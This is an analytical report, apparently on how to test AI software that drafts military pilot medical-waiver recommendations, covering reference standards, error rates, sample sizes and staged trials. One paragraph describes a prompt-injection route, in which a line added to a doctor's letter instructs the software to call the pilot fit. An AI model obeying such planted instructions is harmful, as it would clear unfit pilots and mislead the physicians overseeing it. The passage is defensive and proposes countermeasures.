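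The software could also ground pilots wrongly. If it called every aortic root wider than 40 millimetres an aneurysm, it could bar a whole group of fit pilots from flying fighters. Each flight surgeon might see only one such case in several years and have no reason to suspect a pattern. Comparing restrictions in the waiver tracking system from before and after the software was introduced could reveal it.

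Repeated errors are easier to fix, because one correction to the software can fix them all. If the Air Force kept every draft and recorded which version of the software wrote it, it could also search for the pilots already affected and check them again. It is harder to identify the patients affected when a flight surgeon has been misreading letters for years.

Adding a second model to check the first may not help if both have the same weakness. Genovese and colleagues describe a system built on GPT-4 that consistently scored machine-written summaries above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human version. In another study they review, a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgment more closely than GPT-4 alone did, though the study used general questions rather than medical records.

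### Changes of model and policy

If an air force uses a commercial model, the supplier may replace it every few months, and the new model may handle some files worse even if it is better overall. Croxford and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the instructions made GPT-4o worse at grading summaries, and that the value of such examples depended heavily on the model. Instructions tuned for one model could therefore make the next one perform worse.

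The same model can make much larger or smaller errors depending on its instructions. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which a model based on GPT-4o scored answers to medical questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when the researchers added examples to the instructions, and to 0.62 when they added scoring guidelines. Editing a few lines of a waiver tool's instructions could change its drafts as much as replacing the model would, so the team should retest the tool after either change.

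A change of policy creates the opposite problem, because the software stays the same when it should change. If the Air Force shortened the wait after an operation, software trained on old waivers would keep recommending the longer one. Those waivers were correct when physicians wrote them, so checking the training data for mistakes would not reveal the problem. To avoid this, each past decision needs a date and the rule that applied at the time. A stronger model trained on the same undated files might only reproduce the old policy more accurately.

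### Pressure from people who want a clearance

Pilots want to fly, squadrons need them, and flight surgeons usually want to help. Software gives people new ways to act on these old motives. Pilots talk to one another and would soon learn which words tended to lead to a restriction. A pilot who had been told that "blacked out" led to months of tests might say he "felt light-headed" instead. A flight surgeon in the room can ask what he means, but software that reads the note later has only the milder words.

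The flight surgeon can also shape the draft without writing anything false. Suppose each draft of the captain's summary has a 10% chance of understating her risk, and the surgeon doesn't like the first one. If she generates five and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one understates the risk is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%

The surgeon may honestly think that the most favourable draft is the best written. A prototype as quick as MEDAL would produce five drafts in under three minutes, while few physicians would write the same summary five times by hand. A better model would lower the 10%, but the surgeon could respond by asking for more drafts.

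A cruder method is to hand in an outside doctor's letter with an added line telling the software to describe the pilot as fit. This could work because language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they read. No such case is publicly known in aviation medicine, and a pilot who forged a line would endanger his career. Better models may resist such tricks, and staff could reduce the risk further by getting letters directly from the doctors who wrote them.

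The Air Force could counter the subtler pressure by recording every draft and every change to the instructions, and showing that history to the waiver authority. If a physician there saw that the captain's surgeon had rejected four drafts with restrictions before submitting one without any, the physician could call the surgeon and ask why. The surgeon might have a good reason, such as having used the original scan to correct an error in the first four.

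## What counts as a correct clearance decision

Suppose a program reads the captain's file and recommends that she fly only with a second pilot. To score that recommendation, a tester needs a reference standard, meaning an answer to treat as correct. The tester could look up what the waiver authority decided, ask a new panel of specialists to judge the same file, or wait several years to see what happens to her aorta.

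The answers may well conflict. The waiver authority may have let her fly fighters without restrictions, a panel might keep her out of them, and she may never have a problem with her aorta. Testers should choose the standard before they see the software's results, or they could pick whichever one makes the software look most accurate.

According to *Evidence-Based Aeromedical Assessments* (2025), the value of a fitness assessment depends on complete medical information, a valid way of estimating risk and genuine indicators of flight safety. All three are hard to get for pilots. Past decisions may rest on incomplete files, specialists can misjudge a risk, and an uneventful career doesn't prove that a pilot was fit.

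### Agreement with past decisions

Past decisions are the easiest reference standard to obtain, because the Air Force already has thousands of them. The closest precedent for testing against them used no AI. Before the ACS adopted its AMRAAM risk matrix, Mayes and colleagues checked whether physicians using the matrix would make the same recommendations the ACS had made without it.

The study used 100 cases drawn at random from the ACS's work in 2019, half from in-person visits and half from file reviews. All the patients were pilots of crewed aircraft. One investigator removed the pilots' identities and took no part in the reviews. The reviewers, who did not see the original recommendations, came from fields such as cardiology, psychiatry and sleep medicine. They followed the ACS's normal routine, including a full case conference for each pilot the ACS had originally seen in person. One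 case had no final recommendation, which left 99.

In 88 of the 99 cases, the new recommendation was identical to the old one, including any restrictions. In the other 11, the reviewers were less restrictive with the matrix in eight cases and more restrictive in three.

| Change from the 2019 recommendation | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified without a waiver, instead of an unrestricted waiver | 2 | The Air Force had relaxed the standard since 2019 |
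| Unrestricted waiver instead of a restricted one | 5 | The reviewers judged the risk more leniently |
| Restricted waiver with fewer restrictions | 1 | The reviewers judged the risk more leniently |
| Restricted waiver instead of an unrestricted one | 2 | The ACS had wrongly left out a restriction in 2019 |
| Restricted waiver with tighter restrictions | 1 | The pilot needed another month or two to start treatment and see whether it worked |

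To measure overall agreement, the researchers ranked the possible recommendations by strictness, from "medically qualified" to "disqualified". They then calculated a polychoric correlation, which treats ranked categories as ranges on a continuous scale. It came to 0.94, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is very high, but a program that was always one step too lenient could also have a high correlation and still clear unfit pilots.

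Raw agreement can mislead too, because most cases end the same way. The ACS recommended a return to flying in 90% of its evaluations in 2021, so a program that recommended a return for everyone would have agreed with the ACS on that question 90% of the time. The 88 matches are more impressive because a match also required the reviewers to choose the same restrictions.

The 11 differences show what is wrong with using past decisions as the standard. A program that copied all 99 old recommendations would get a perfect score, even though it would repeat both omissions and require waivers for two pilots who no longer need them. A program that got those four cases right and matched the other 95 would score only 96%. Testers who chose the program with the higher score would therefore choose the worse one.

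Both omissions were wrong clearances, because the pilots should have had restrictions. Mayes and colleagues report that neither omission affected flight safety while the waiver lasted, but that the restrictions were needed to prevent operational risk later in the pilots' careers. With two errors in 99 cases, the answer key is wrong for about one pilot in 50, which makes it too inaccurate to test whether software meets the 0.1% threshold that follows from a loss ratio of 1,000 to 1.

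The old recommendations may also contain more than two errors. The ACS's physicians re-examined only the cases in which the old and new recommendations differed, so a restriction they missed both in 2019 and with the matrix would have counted as agreement. This is a real possibility because the reviewers worked in the same unit that had made the original recommendations. Some may have remembered a case even without the pilot's name, and all had helped refine the matrix and may have wanted it to succeed. Mayes and colleagues acknowledge both risks and argue that hiding the old recommendations reduced them.

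They also see a clear tendency for the matrix to be less restrictive, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Excluding the two policy changes and the two omissions, the reviewers were more lenient in six cases and stricter in one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. One of the six was a fighter pilot who could have continued to fly high-performance aircraft under the new recommendation. Comparing the two recommendations can't show whether the ACS was too cautious about him in 2019 or the reviewers were too lenient later.

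### Whether acceptance shows correctness

Mayes and colleagues concede that the old recommendations could in theory have been poor. But the waiver authority accepted more than 98% of the ACS's recommendations in 2019, and they take this as a sign that the old process was a reasonable benchmark.

The high acceptance rate is some evidence that the ACS's recommendations are sound, since the ACS would have had reason to worry if the authority had rejected a third of them. But the rate would be high whether the authority checked every recommendation carefully and found nearly all of them right, or deferred to the specialists.

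Suppose the ACS is right 99% of the time. The authority rejects every wrong recommendation, along with 1% of the right ones for reasons of its own. The share it accepts is:

0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980, or 98.0%

Now suppose the ACS is right only 90% of the time, and the authority accepts 99% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones:

(0.90 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.981, or 98.1%

The acceptance rates are almost the same, although the ACS is wrong ten times as often in the second calculation. Readers therefore can't judge the ACS's accuracy from the 98% figure unless they also know how good the authority is at spotting ACS errors.

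The authority may be deferring to the ACS, because the ACS has the specialists and the authority usually has only the file. The two omissions also suggest this. Mayes and colleagues refer to the period of the waiver in both cases, which implies that the authority granted both waivers without the missing restriction. Two cases are too few to prove that the authority rarely checks, but they are the only known errors in the sample, and the authority apparently caught neither.

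The Air Force could investigate this fairly easily. The ACS makes about 2,000 recommendations a year, so the authority turned down at most about 40 in 2019, and someone could read all of them. If the authority rejected them for medical mistakes, its acceptance of the others would be stronger evidence that those were medically sound. If it rejected them because a squadron was short of pilots, the acceptance rate would be little evidence of medical soundness. The waiver authority's physicians could also record their own decision on a random sample of cases before opening the ACS's recommendation. How often they then changed their minds would directly measure deference, although changing one's mind after reading a cardiologist's reasons is often sensible.

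A software company could use the same defence by pointing out that flight surgeons sign 98% of its drafts, and that claim would need the same scrutiny.

### How much physicians disagree

A new panel can apply the current rules and may notice a restriction that the ACS forgot in 2019. But its decision depends on its members, because physicians with different jobs can judge the same patient quite differently.

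Doctors in different specialties can rate the same patient's health differently. *Mind the gap* compared surgeons' and anaesthesiologists' ratings of surgical patients on a standard scale of physical health. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.25 between the two professions. Against an expert board, kappa was 0.36 for the anaesthesiologists and 0.21 for the surgeons, who tended to rate patients as healthier. More than 80% of the patients fell into two neighbouring categories, which can make kappa low even when most disagreements are small. The study did not assess fitness to fly, but a surgeon who has just repaired a pilot's lung may well be more optimistic about it than the physician responsible for clearing her to fly.

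Disagreements within the ACS are harder to measure. In the AMRAAM study, each specialist scored the medical events separately before the group settled on one score. Mayes and colleagues report the agreed recommendations, but not how much the specialists' scores differed before they talked. The separate scores would be very useful for testing software, because they would show how often qualified physicians disagree before hearing each other's reasons.

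Benjy Park, the drone-flying physician whose severity ratings Heacock compared with the ACS's, is an Air Force colonel. His experience is relevant because drone pilots face different dangers. According to Air Force Medicine's *Medical standards changing for RPA pilots*, drone pilots who have finished undergraduate training no longer have to meet the standards for crews who fly at altitude, though their standards are still higher than those for airmen who don't fly.

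Park knows firsthand what a dizzy spell could do to someone flying a drone. But he is one person, so his ratings combine what drone pilots know with his own judgment. If he rates a seizure as less severe than the ACS does, the comparison can't show who is right or whether another drone pilot would agree with him. Asking five or six pilot-physicians to rate the same cases would show how much they differ.

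Countries also disagree about who is fit to fly. ICAO warns that if one country's medical requirements are stricter than the international standards, a pilot it refuses may seek a licence in a less demanding country, which ICAO calls "medical tourism". The same pilot can be unfit in one country and fit in another without either examiner having made a mistake. A decision is therefore correct only under a particular set of rules and level of accepted risk, and a panel needs both in writing before it starts.

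The panel also needs members from outside the ACS, because physicians who trained and work together may overlook the same things. Each member should read the file as it stood on the day of the original decision, without later notes that reveal what happened, and write down an answer before the group discusses the case. If they all start from the same draft or hear the most senior cardiologist first, five physicians may provide little more information than one.

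Some cases will remain disputed. If three members would restrict the captain and two would not, it would be unfair to mark a program wrong for matching the minority. The tester could accept either answer or report disputed cases separately. Leaving them out would make the program look better than it is, because only the easy cases would remain. An answer that no member would accept, such as letting her fly fighters with an untreated aneurysm, is wrong even if the members disagree about the other options.

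A panel that reviews only the file can't account for facts missing from it. If a pilot has hidden two fainting spells, five specialists and a language model may all wrongly agree that she is fit. Letting the panel also interview and examine some of the pilots would show how often this changes its decision, but it would take far more of the specialists' time, so it is realistic only for a small sample.

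### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Clearance decisions are hard to judge by what later happens to the pilot, although that seems a more objective standard than anyone's opinion, because the decision itself affects which outcomes anyone can observe. The Air Force can find out whether the captain would become incapacitated in the air only if it lets her fly. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcomes that would show whether a decision was right exist only for the people whom earlier decision-makers approved.

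Suppose 100 pilots have a widened aorta. The ACS clears the 70 whose aortic valve is normal and grounds the 30 whose valve has two flaps instead of three. If the cleared pilots have an annual risk of 0.5%, software trained on their flying records would estimate the same risk for any pilot with a widened aorta. It could not account for the valve, because every pilot in its data had a normal one. If the 30 grounded pilots have an annual risk of 3%, the software would rate them at 0.5% and clear them.

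The problem is only partial for pilots. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, but a grounded pilot still has her illness. If the captain's aorta tears while she is at her desk, the tear will appear in her medical record. When an illness strikes at random times, an event on the ground is as informative about a pilot's annual risk as one in the air. Researchers could therefore follow the 30 grounded pilots through their records and find that their risk was six times as high.

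The records of grounded pilots can't show the effects of flying itself, such as whether hard turns make a tear more likely or whether a stiff neck would make a pilot miss a glider. The records of restricted pilots have the same gap. Ten safe years in transports are good evidence that the captain can fly transports, but weak evidence about flying fighters.

Comparing the two groups' records can also mislead because cleared pilots have a strong reason to hide symptoms, while grounded pilots have less to lose by reporting them. Suppose 4% of each group has fainting spells in a year, but only half of the affected cleared pilots report them, while all of the affected grounded pilots do. The records would show 2% among cleared pilots and 4% among grounded ones, so the grounded pilots would appear sicker even though both groups fainted at the same rate.

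Pilots' medical records are also incomplete. *Integrating Commercial Healthcare Datasets for Aeromedical Risk Analyses*, which the research organisation MITRE produced for the FAA, describes the agency's medical information on pilots as limited in detail and possibly biased by underreporting. It also notes that pilots drop out of the records for unknown reasons. A pilot who stops renewing his certificate may have lost interest in flying or had a stroke. Military records have a similar gap when a grounded pilot leaves the service and sees civilian doctors.

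Policy changes can supply some of the missing outcomes. When the Air Force shortened the wait after a migraine, it began to collect flying records for pilots it would previously have kept grounded. An article on the Air Force Medicine website quotes Tanisha Hammill, an official in the Air Force Surgeon General's office, as saying that database analyses tend to lead to policy changes more directly than laboratory research does. Outcomes under a relaxed rule would guide the next relaxation better than the opinions of physicians who have only seen the old rule. But if clinicians first return the pilots they feel surest about, early results will look better than later ones.

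Even with complete records, the Air Force can learn little from one pilot's outcome, because serious events are rare. Suppose nobody knows whether the captain's annual risk is an acceptable 1% or an unacceptable 5%. Her chance of a year without an event is 99% at the lower risk and 95% at the higher, so one uneventful year barely helps to distinguish them. Over 20 years, the chances of no event fall to 82% and 36%. That difference is large enough to be fairly useful, but by then she would be about to retire.

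### The FAA's review of 51 fatal accidents

One pilot's outcome reveals so little that researchers have to study groups. The FAA's *Modernizing Medical Standards for Non-Insulin Dependent Diabetes Mellitus Cases* (2026) uses a review of fatal accidents to support a proposal to let examiners directly certify pilots with diabetes who do not need insulin. These pilots' initial applications now go through a special review that takes 64 days on average.

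The agency searched its toxicology databases and found 51 pilots in fatal accidents between 2008 and 2025 who had used diabetes medicines other than insulin. Its medical office read the available autopsy, toxicology and accident records, and the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American civil accidents. In 50 cases, the office judged it unlikely that diabetes, its complications or the medicines had contributed. The other case was still under investigation.

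The review is fairly persuasive evidence that diabetes seldom causes fatal crashes among the pilots who were flying. Searching by toxicology was a good choice, because a blood test can reveal a medicine that a pilot never told his examiner about. The review also covers 18 years, and studying each accident in detail is much better than counting how many of the dead pilots had diabetes.

The FAA gives no accident rate because it does not compare the 51 accidents with the number of pilots who took these medicines. If 5,000 of them flew each year, the rate would be about one accident per 1,800 pilot-years, and if 10,000 flew, it would be half that. Either rate would need to be compared with the rate for pilots of the same age who don't have diabetes. The search also left out pilots whose blood sugar dropped in flight but who landed safely, some of whom may have come close to crashing.

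The word "improbable" also depends on judgment. Low blood sugar is hard to prove after a death because the body keeps using up glucose. The physicians who made the judgments work for the agency that proposed the change, and outsiders can't easily repeat their work because the toxicology databases are not public. Mills and Davis reviewed accidents involving other conditions and found possible medical links that the official investigators had not blamed. The FAA may be right about diabetes, but its finding would be more convincing if a second group of reviewers, who did not know about the proposal, reached the same conclusion.

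Selective labels are a problem here too, because most of the pilots who had declared their diabetes would have been through the FAA's special review, which the proposal would replace for many future applicants. The declared pilots' safety record is evidence about people whom the stricter process approved. The FAA reduces this problem by telling examiners to keep referring riskier cases, such as applicants who have recently needed help for low blood sugar. It also cites large falls in diabetes complications, including a drop of about two-thirds in the heart attack rate among American adults with the disease between 1990 and 2010. The proposal may well be sensible, but the accident review alone can't show that examiners would refer the right applicants.

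### Health records from people who do not fly

Because there are few pilots to study, researchers can use data from the general population instead. In *Assessing Pilot Aeromedical Risk Using Commercial Healthcare Data*, a MITRE study for the FAA, Slater, Bradbury and colleagues (2023) used 11 years of American electronic health records. They worked with FAA physicians to list 16 conditions that could suddenly stop a pilot from controlling an aircraft or properly handing over control. The list includes heart attacks, strokes and seizures, but also migraines, kidney stones and vertigo.

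Among 302,638 people with diabetes, 49,723 had at least one of these events. The researchers divided that number by the total time they had followed people before a first event:

49,723 ÷ 872,816 person-years = 0.057 events per person-year

This is nearly six times the 1% rule's limit. Taken at face value, it would mean grounding almost every pilot with diabetes, including those the FAA has been clearing.

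The figure is consistent with the FAA's accident review because the two measure different things. A private pilot who flies 100 hours a year spends about 1% of the year in the air, so even an annual risk of 5.7% would mean about a 1 in 1,500 chance of an event in flight each year. Some of those events would not cause a crash. The patients were also probably less healthy than pilots, who must pass regular medical examinations.

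The researchers' definition of an event probably inflates the rate further. They did not use the type of visit to identify events, so a migraine raised at a routine appointment could count the same as one that sent a patient to hospital. They also counted any diagnosis of atrial fibrillation as incapacitating. A program trained on these labels would learn to ground the airline pilot with mild palpitations whom Gray and colleagues considered fit to fly.

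Other choices push the rate down. The study included only patients who had a visit at least a year after their diagnosis, which would exclude anyone who died of a heart attack in the first few months. Events treated outside the hospitals in the database would also be missing. The researchers left out subtle incapacitation, such as slowed reactions.

Slater and colleagues warn against applying one average risk to everybody, because it is too high for many people and too low for others. They first tried to sort patients with an existing index of diabetes complications, but it did not separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. Its most severe heart category also includes people who have already had a heart attack, which is one of the events the researchers were trying to predict.

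They then developed their own method, starting with a list of factors linked to diabetes from a clinical reference tool and matching each factor to the codes that hospitals use. They chose among the factors by calculating each one's information gain, which is how much knowing that factor reduces the uncertainty about whether a patient will have an event. Finally, they grouped patients by how many of the chosen factors each had and calculated each group's event rate, so that a regulator could compare it with an acceptable level of risk.

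This approach could help physicians choose a likelihood for the ACS's matrix, since it would replace a handful of small studies with data from hundreds of thousands of patients. It is still crude because every chosen factor counts equally and each measurement is classed as either normal or abnormal, so blood sugar slightly above the limit has the same effect as blood sugar far above it. The researchers recommend refining the weighting and the measurement categories, and selecting patients who are more like pilots. Until those changes are made and the predictions are checked against real pilots, the rates are better for ranking groups by risk than for deciding whether a particular pilot's risk is under 1%.

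### Using the three standards together

Each standard can support a different claim about a program that recommends clearances.

| Reference standard | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Past decision | Whether the program would change current practice, and in which cases | Whether current practice is right, or still follows the rules |
| Fresh expert panel | Whether informed specialists would accept the recommendation under today's rules | Whether the file is complete, or who is right when the specialists split |
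| Later outcome | Whether groups of pilots have about as many medical events as predicted | Whether one pilot's clearance was right, or how a grounded pilot would have fared in the air |

The panel's judgment should be the main standard, because whether a clearance is correct depends on the risk at the time, and only a panel can judge that risk from what the physicians could have known. One torn aorta would not prove the panel wrong. But if 15 of 100 pilots like the captain have a tear within three years, the panel's estimates were far too low, and its members should revise them before they judge another case.

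Past decisions can help decide which cases the panel reads. In the AMRAAM study, the physicians found the two missing restrictions by looking at the 11 cases in which the recommendations differed. A panel testing software should read every case in which the software and the past decision differ, and a random sample of those in which they agree. Without that sample, a restriction that both had missed would count in the software's favour.

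## How to test the software before and during use

The ACS recommends a return to flying in about 90% of its cases. An older account of the unit, Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Aeromedical Consultation Service critical to "Fly, Fight, Win"*, put the share at 88% of some 2,000 requests a year. A program that approved every file unread would therefore look about 90% accurate while clearing every unfit pilot, so testers need measures that such a program would fail.

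### Two error rates instead of one score

The wrong-clearance rate is the share of pilots who should have stayed grounded whom the program would clear. The wrong-grounding rate is the share of fit pilots whom it would ground. Each rate has its own denominator, so hundreds of easy approvals don't lower the wrong-clearance rate, which is calculated only from the few pilots who are unfit.

The table compares four invented programs on 1,000 pilots, 900 fit and 100 unfit. The last column uses the earlier loss ratio, counting each wrong clearance as 1,000 and each wrong grounding as 1.

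| Program | Overall accuracy | Unfit pilots cleared, of 100 | Fit pilots grounded, of 900 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everyone | 90% | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Lenient | 95.1% | 40 | 9 | 40,009 |
| Cautious | 89% | 2 | 108 | 2,108 |
| Grounds everyone | 10% | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The lenient program is the most accurate and would put 40 unfit pilots back in the air. The cautious one is less accurate than a program that never reads the file, yet does far less harm. At this loss ratio, though, even the cautious program does worse than grounding everyone. A program that cleared all 900 fit pilots would beat grounding everyone only if its wrong-clearance rate were below:

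900 / (100 × 1,000) = 0.009, or 0.9%

A target of about 1% is therefore a reasonable starting point for the ACS's caseload, but it does not suit every condition. In *Aeromedical decision-making for asymptomatic cerebral cavernous malformations in military pilots*, specialists disqualified 11 of 22 pilots. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.1% when half the pilots are unfit and 4.9% when only 2% are. The limit applies to the final decision. A physician may catch some of the software's errors, but testers should measure how many before relying on that review.

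In many wrong clearances, the error is a missing restriction, so testers should also report how often the program clears pilots without a restriction they need. Otherwise a program could get a perfect score by correctly deciding which pilots may fly, even if it made mistakes about which aircraft they may fly.

The test should also include files that lack the information needed for a decision. Mayes and colleagues left out cases that the ACS had sent back for more information, which made sense because they were comparing final recommendations. Software in daily use will receive such files, and sending them back is often correct. But a program can lower both error rates by sending back every hard case, so testers should also report how often it sends files back.

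### Calibration

Some programs give a probability instead of a yes or no. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match what happens. If a program gives each of 500 pilots a 1% annual risk of a medical event, about five of them should have one within a year. Twelve events would be strong evidence that the program's estimates are too low, because a true risk of 1% would produce twelve or more only about one time in 180.

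Good calibration is not enough by itself. A program that gave every ACS patient a 10% chance of being unfit would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish the captain from anyone else. Calibration is also hardest to check at the low probabilities that matter most for clearance. If a program gives each of 1,000 pilots a 0.1% chance of being unfit, a panel of specialists should find about one unfit pilot among them. If the panel finds three, the true risk may be three times the program's estimate, or the difference may be due to chance. Even if the estimates were correct, the panel would find three or more unfit pilots about 8% of the time.

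*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes language models that found facts in patients' records accurately but still made clinically significant errors. It says a model's readiness for use depends partly on its calibration and on whether it gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. Testers of waiver software could check for this consistency by running each file several times with slightly different instructions. If the software finds a captain fit to fly fighters in four runs and unfit in the fifth, testers should count her result as unstable, even if the majority answer is right.

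### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a program's true wrong-clearance rate is r, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no errors on n unfit pilots is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who sees no errors can ask how high r could be before such a clean run became unlikely, with a chance of only 5%. That value is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unfit pilots tested, with no wrong clearance | 95% upper bound on the wrong-clearance rate |
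|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 225 | 1.3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The waiver guide reports five refusals among trained pilots in the captain's group of diseases, and eleven pilots were disqualified for brain malformations. A program could get all five refusals right and still wrongly clear almost half of such pilots in the long run. About 225 cases, a tenth of the ACS's 2021 caseload, did not end in a recommendation to return. Even if a program got all of those right, the result would not show that its rate of wrong clearances is below 1%.

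The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Aerospace and Operational Medicine* says the ACS now handles about 2,300 waivers a year. If a tenth of them end in refusal, it would take almost 16 months to collect 299 new refusals, and longer if the test covered only pilots, because the ACS also assesses other aircrew. Old files are quicker to collect, but the decisions in them may be based on outdated standards.

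Copying the sample size of the AMRAAM study would be a mistake. Mayes and colleagues chose 100 cases because they estimated, using a standard calculation, that this would be enough to detect a difference in correlation of about 0.27. That suited a study of overall agreement. But if about ten of 100 pilots should stay grounded and the software wrongly clears none of them, the upper bound on its wrong-clearance rate is still 26%.

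A good program can also fail a test that allows no errors. A program with a true error rate of 0.3%, less than a third of the 1% limit, would get through 299 cases without an error only 41% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. Testers can instead use 473 unfit pilots and allow one error, and a pass would also show a rate below 1%. They have to choose that plan before testing starts. If they start with 299, see one error and then extend the test to 473, a program with a true rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

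These calculations assume that the reference standard is right and that the cases are independent, and neither is guaranteed. Waivers expire, so the same pilot may have three files in the archive, and 299 files from 120 pilots are weaker evidence than one file from each of 299 pilots. The developers and the testers must also divide the archive by pilot. If the captain's 2023 file went to the developers and her 2026 renewal to the testers, the program might seem better at assessing her aorta than it is, because the developers had used her earlier file to build it.

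The wrong-grounding rate is much easier to estimate, because fit pilots are plentiful. With about 2,000 of them, testers could measure a rate of 5% to within about one percentage point.

### Rare conditions and constructed cases

A low overall wrong-clearance rate can hide complete failure on one condition. If a program cleared all five refused pilots in the captain's group and made no other mistakes among 225 unfit pilots, its wrong-clearance rate would be 2.2% overall but 100% for pilots like the captain. Errors also need to be counted separately for each type of aircraft, because a program may handle transports well but fail to account for the lack of anyone else to land a single-seat fighter.

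Testers cannot get a full count of cases for every combination of condition and aircraft. The waiver guide covers more than a hundred conditions, so even with just three groups of aircraft there are over 300 combinations, more than the number of refusals in a year. Testers could pool conditions that endanger a flight in the same way, such as those that can cause fainting. Pooling helps only if the software makes similar mistakes on all of them, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. Where a condition has too few cases, the simplest answer is to use the software only to gather documents, not to make recommendations.

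Constructed cases can fill some of the gap. A physician takes a realistic file and changes one fact that ought to change the answer:

- the captain's aortic valve has two flaps instead of three;
- an operation is planned instead of done;
- the pilot has moved from a two-seat transport to a fighter;
- the letter that excludes a seizure has gone missing.

A physician should change a fact in a pilot's file that affects fitness to fly, such as the condition of a heart valve, and check that the program changes its recommendation or reports that it can't make one. The physician should also change facts that don't matter, such as the name of the hospital, and check that the recommendation stays the same. Because the original and changed files differ by only one fact, comparing them isolates the cause of an error. If the program misses the valve problem in all 20 of 20 files, its developers can look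 for the fault.

However, 300 constructed files do not replace 299 real patients, because they reflect their author's habits and contain only the traps the author thought of. Testing with them can prove that a program has a weakness, but a clean result doesn't show how often the program will fail on real pilots.

### From synthetic records to live use

Testing should start where a mistake can't hurt anyone and move closer to real decisions only if the software performs well. The table gives a workable sequence for software that drafts or recommends. The commanders who set the loss ratio should also set the exact limits.

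| Stage | Condition for starting | When to stop | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | A written list of what the software may do and what counts as an error | The software invents a result or reverses a fact, and the team can't explain why | Wrong rules, bad arithmetic, "planned" read as "done" |
| Past cases held back from development | No unexplained faults on synthetic records, and a frozen version of the software | Wrong clearances exceed the number set in advance | Errors on long, untidy records, and weak results for particular conditions |
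| Silent trial | An upper bound below the agreed limit on past cases | Wrong clearances exceed the limit, or too many drafts arrive late or incomplete | Missing letters, new document formats, a different mix of patients |
| Supervised use | A silent trial within the limits, trained physicians and a way to report errors | A pilot receives a clearance that no specialist on the panel would accept | Changes in how physicians and pilots behave |
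| Monitoring | Supervised use without an unresolved serious error | Results on a fixed set of test cases get worse, or decisions shift without a known reason | Changes in the model, the rules or the patients |

As far as is publicly known, MEDAL has used only synthetic records. By December 2025, according to Hammer, the team was refining it through an approved application programming interface, a controlled channel for exchanging data between programs. This could be a step towards using real records, but Hammer does not say whether any have passed through the interface.

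Mayes and colleagues offer a good order of work for tests on past cases. ACS flight surgeons tried a draft of the matrix on 50 cases, colleagues across the Air Force suggested changes, and the team settled on version 1.0 before it began the comparison with 100 old recommendations. Software developers need to follow the same order. If they read the test files while rewriting the program's instructions, they fit the program to the test. If they fix a fault that the test exposed, they need new cases to show that the fix works.

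Testers also have to account for the files they leave out. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a 2025 study of a summary tool at a Dutch hospital, 292 of about 1,000 discharges in one week qualified for inclusion. Some were excluded because they lacked a finished letter or data that the tool needed. Such exclusions may be sensible, but if testers discard the messy waiver files, the results will overstate how well the software works.

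### Running the software in silence

A silent trial tests whether the software can work with whatever information has arrived by the day of the decision, which old files can't show. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends such a trial because live data reflect the true mix of patients and the irregularities of daily work. It also recommends checking subgroups of patients and running stress tests with deliberately difficult inputs before the software affects care. *AI as an intervention* adds that testers can learn how a model behaves under new conditions without putting patients at risk.

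A trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, shows the method, although it tested a conventional prediction model. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and compared them with the actual stays month by month. A waiver trial would be slower because it would have to wait for the specialists' reports and then for a panel to judge each file, whereas a child's stay ends within days or weeks.

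Researchers sometimes use "shadow-mode", another term for a silent trial, to describe tests on past cases. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses it for an evaluation of 493 past admissions. The language model's choices followed a hospital's antibiotic rules more closely than the clinicians' choices did. The researchers warned that this was not evidence of safety and recommended a trial on live cases next. Anyone who sees a claim that waiver software has passed a silent trial should check whether the cases were live.

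Hiding the software's findings from the flight surgeon protects the trial but can endanger the pilot. Suppose the software finds a note about the captain's old fainting spell, and her flight surgeon is about to send the request without it. A physician who has no part in her case should be able to see the output and alert her flight surgeon to a serious danger. The testers should record each alert and still score the case as it stood beforehand.

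### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Supervised use is the first stage in which the software can change a decision. The closest large example is from ordinary medicine. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers (trained clinicians without a medical degree) to use the electronic record with or without help from a language model. They saw 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

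Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the model (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that the tool was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of a similar tool in Kenya, found meaningfully fewer clinical errors among clinicians who used it. Fewer recorded errors may not lead to many fewer sick patients, because most people with minor illnesses recover anyway. Similarly, software for waivers might make aeromedical summaries more complete without preventing any wrong clearances.

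The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the model, but with about 4,700 patients in that group, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 1,600. That would be fairly reassuring for a clinic, but less so for an air force that wants to know about rare, fatal errors.

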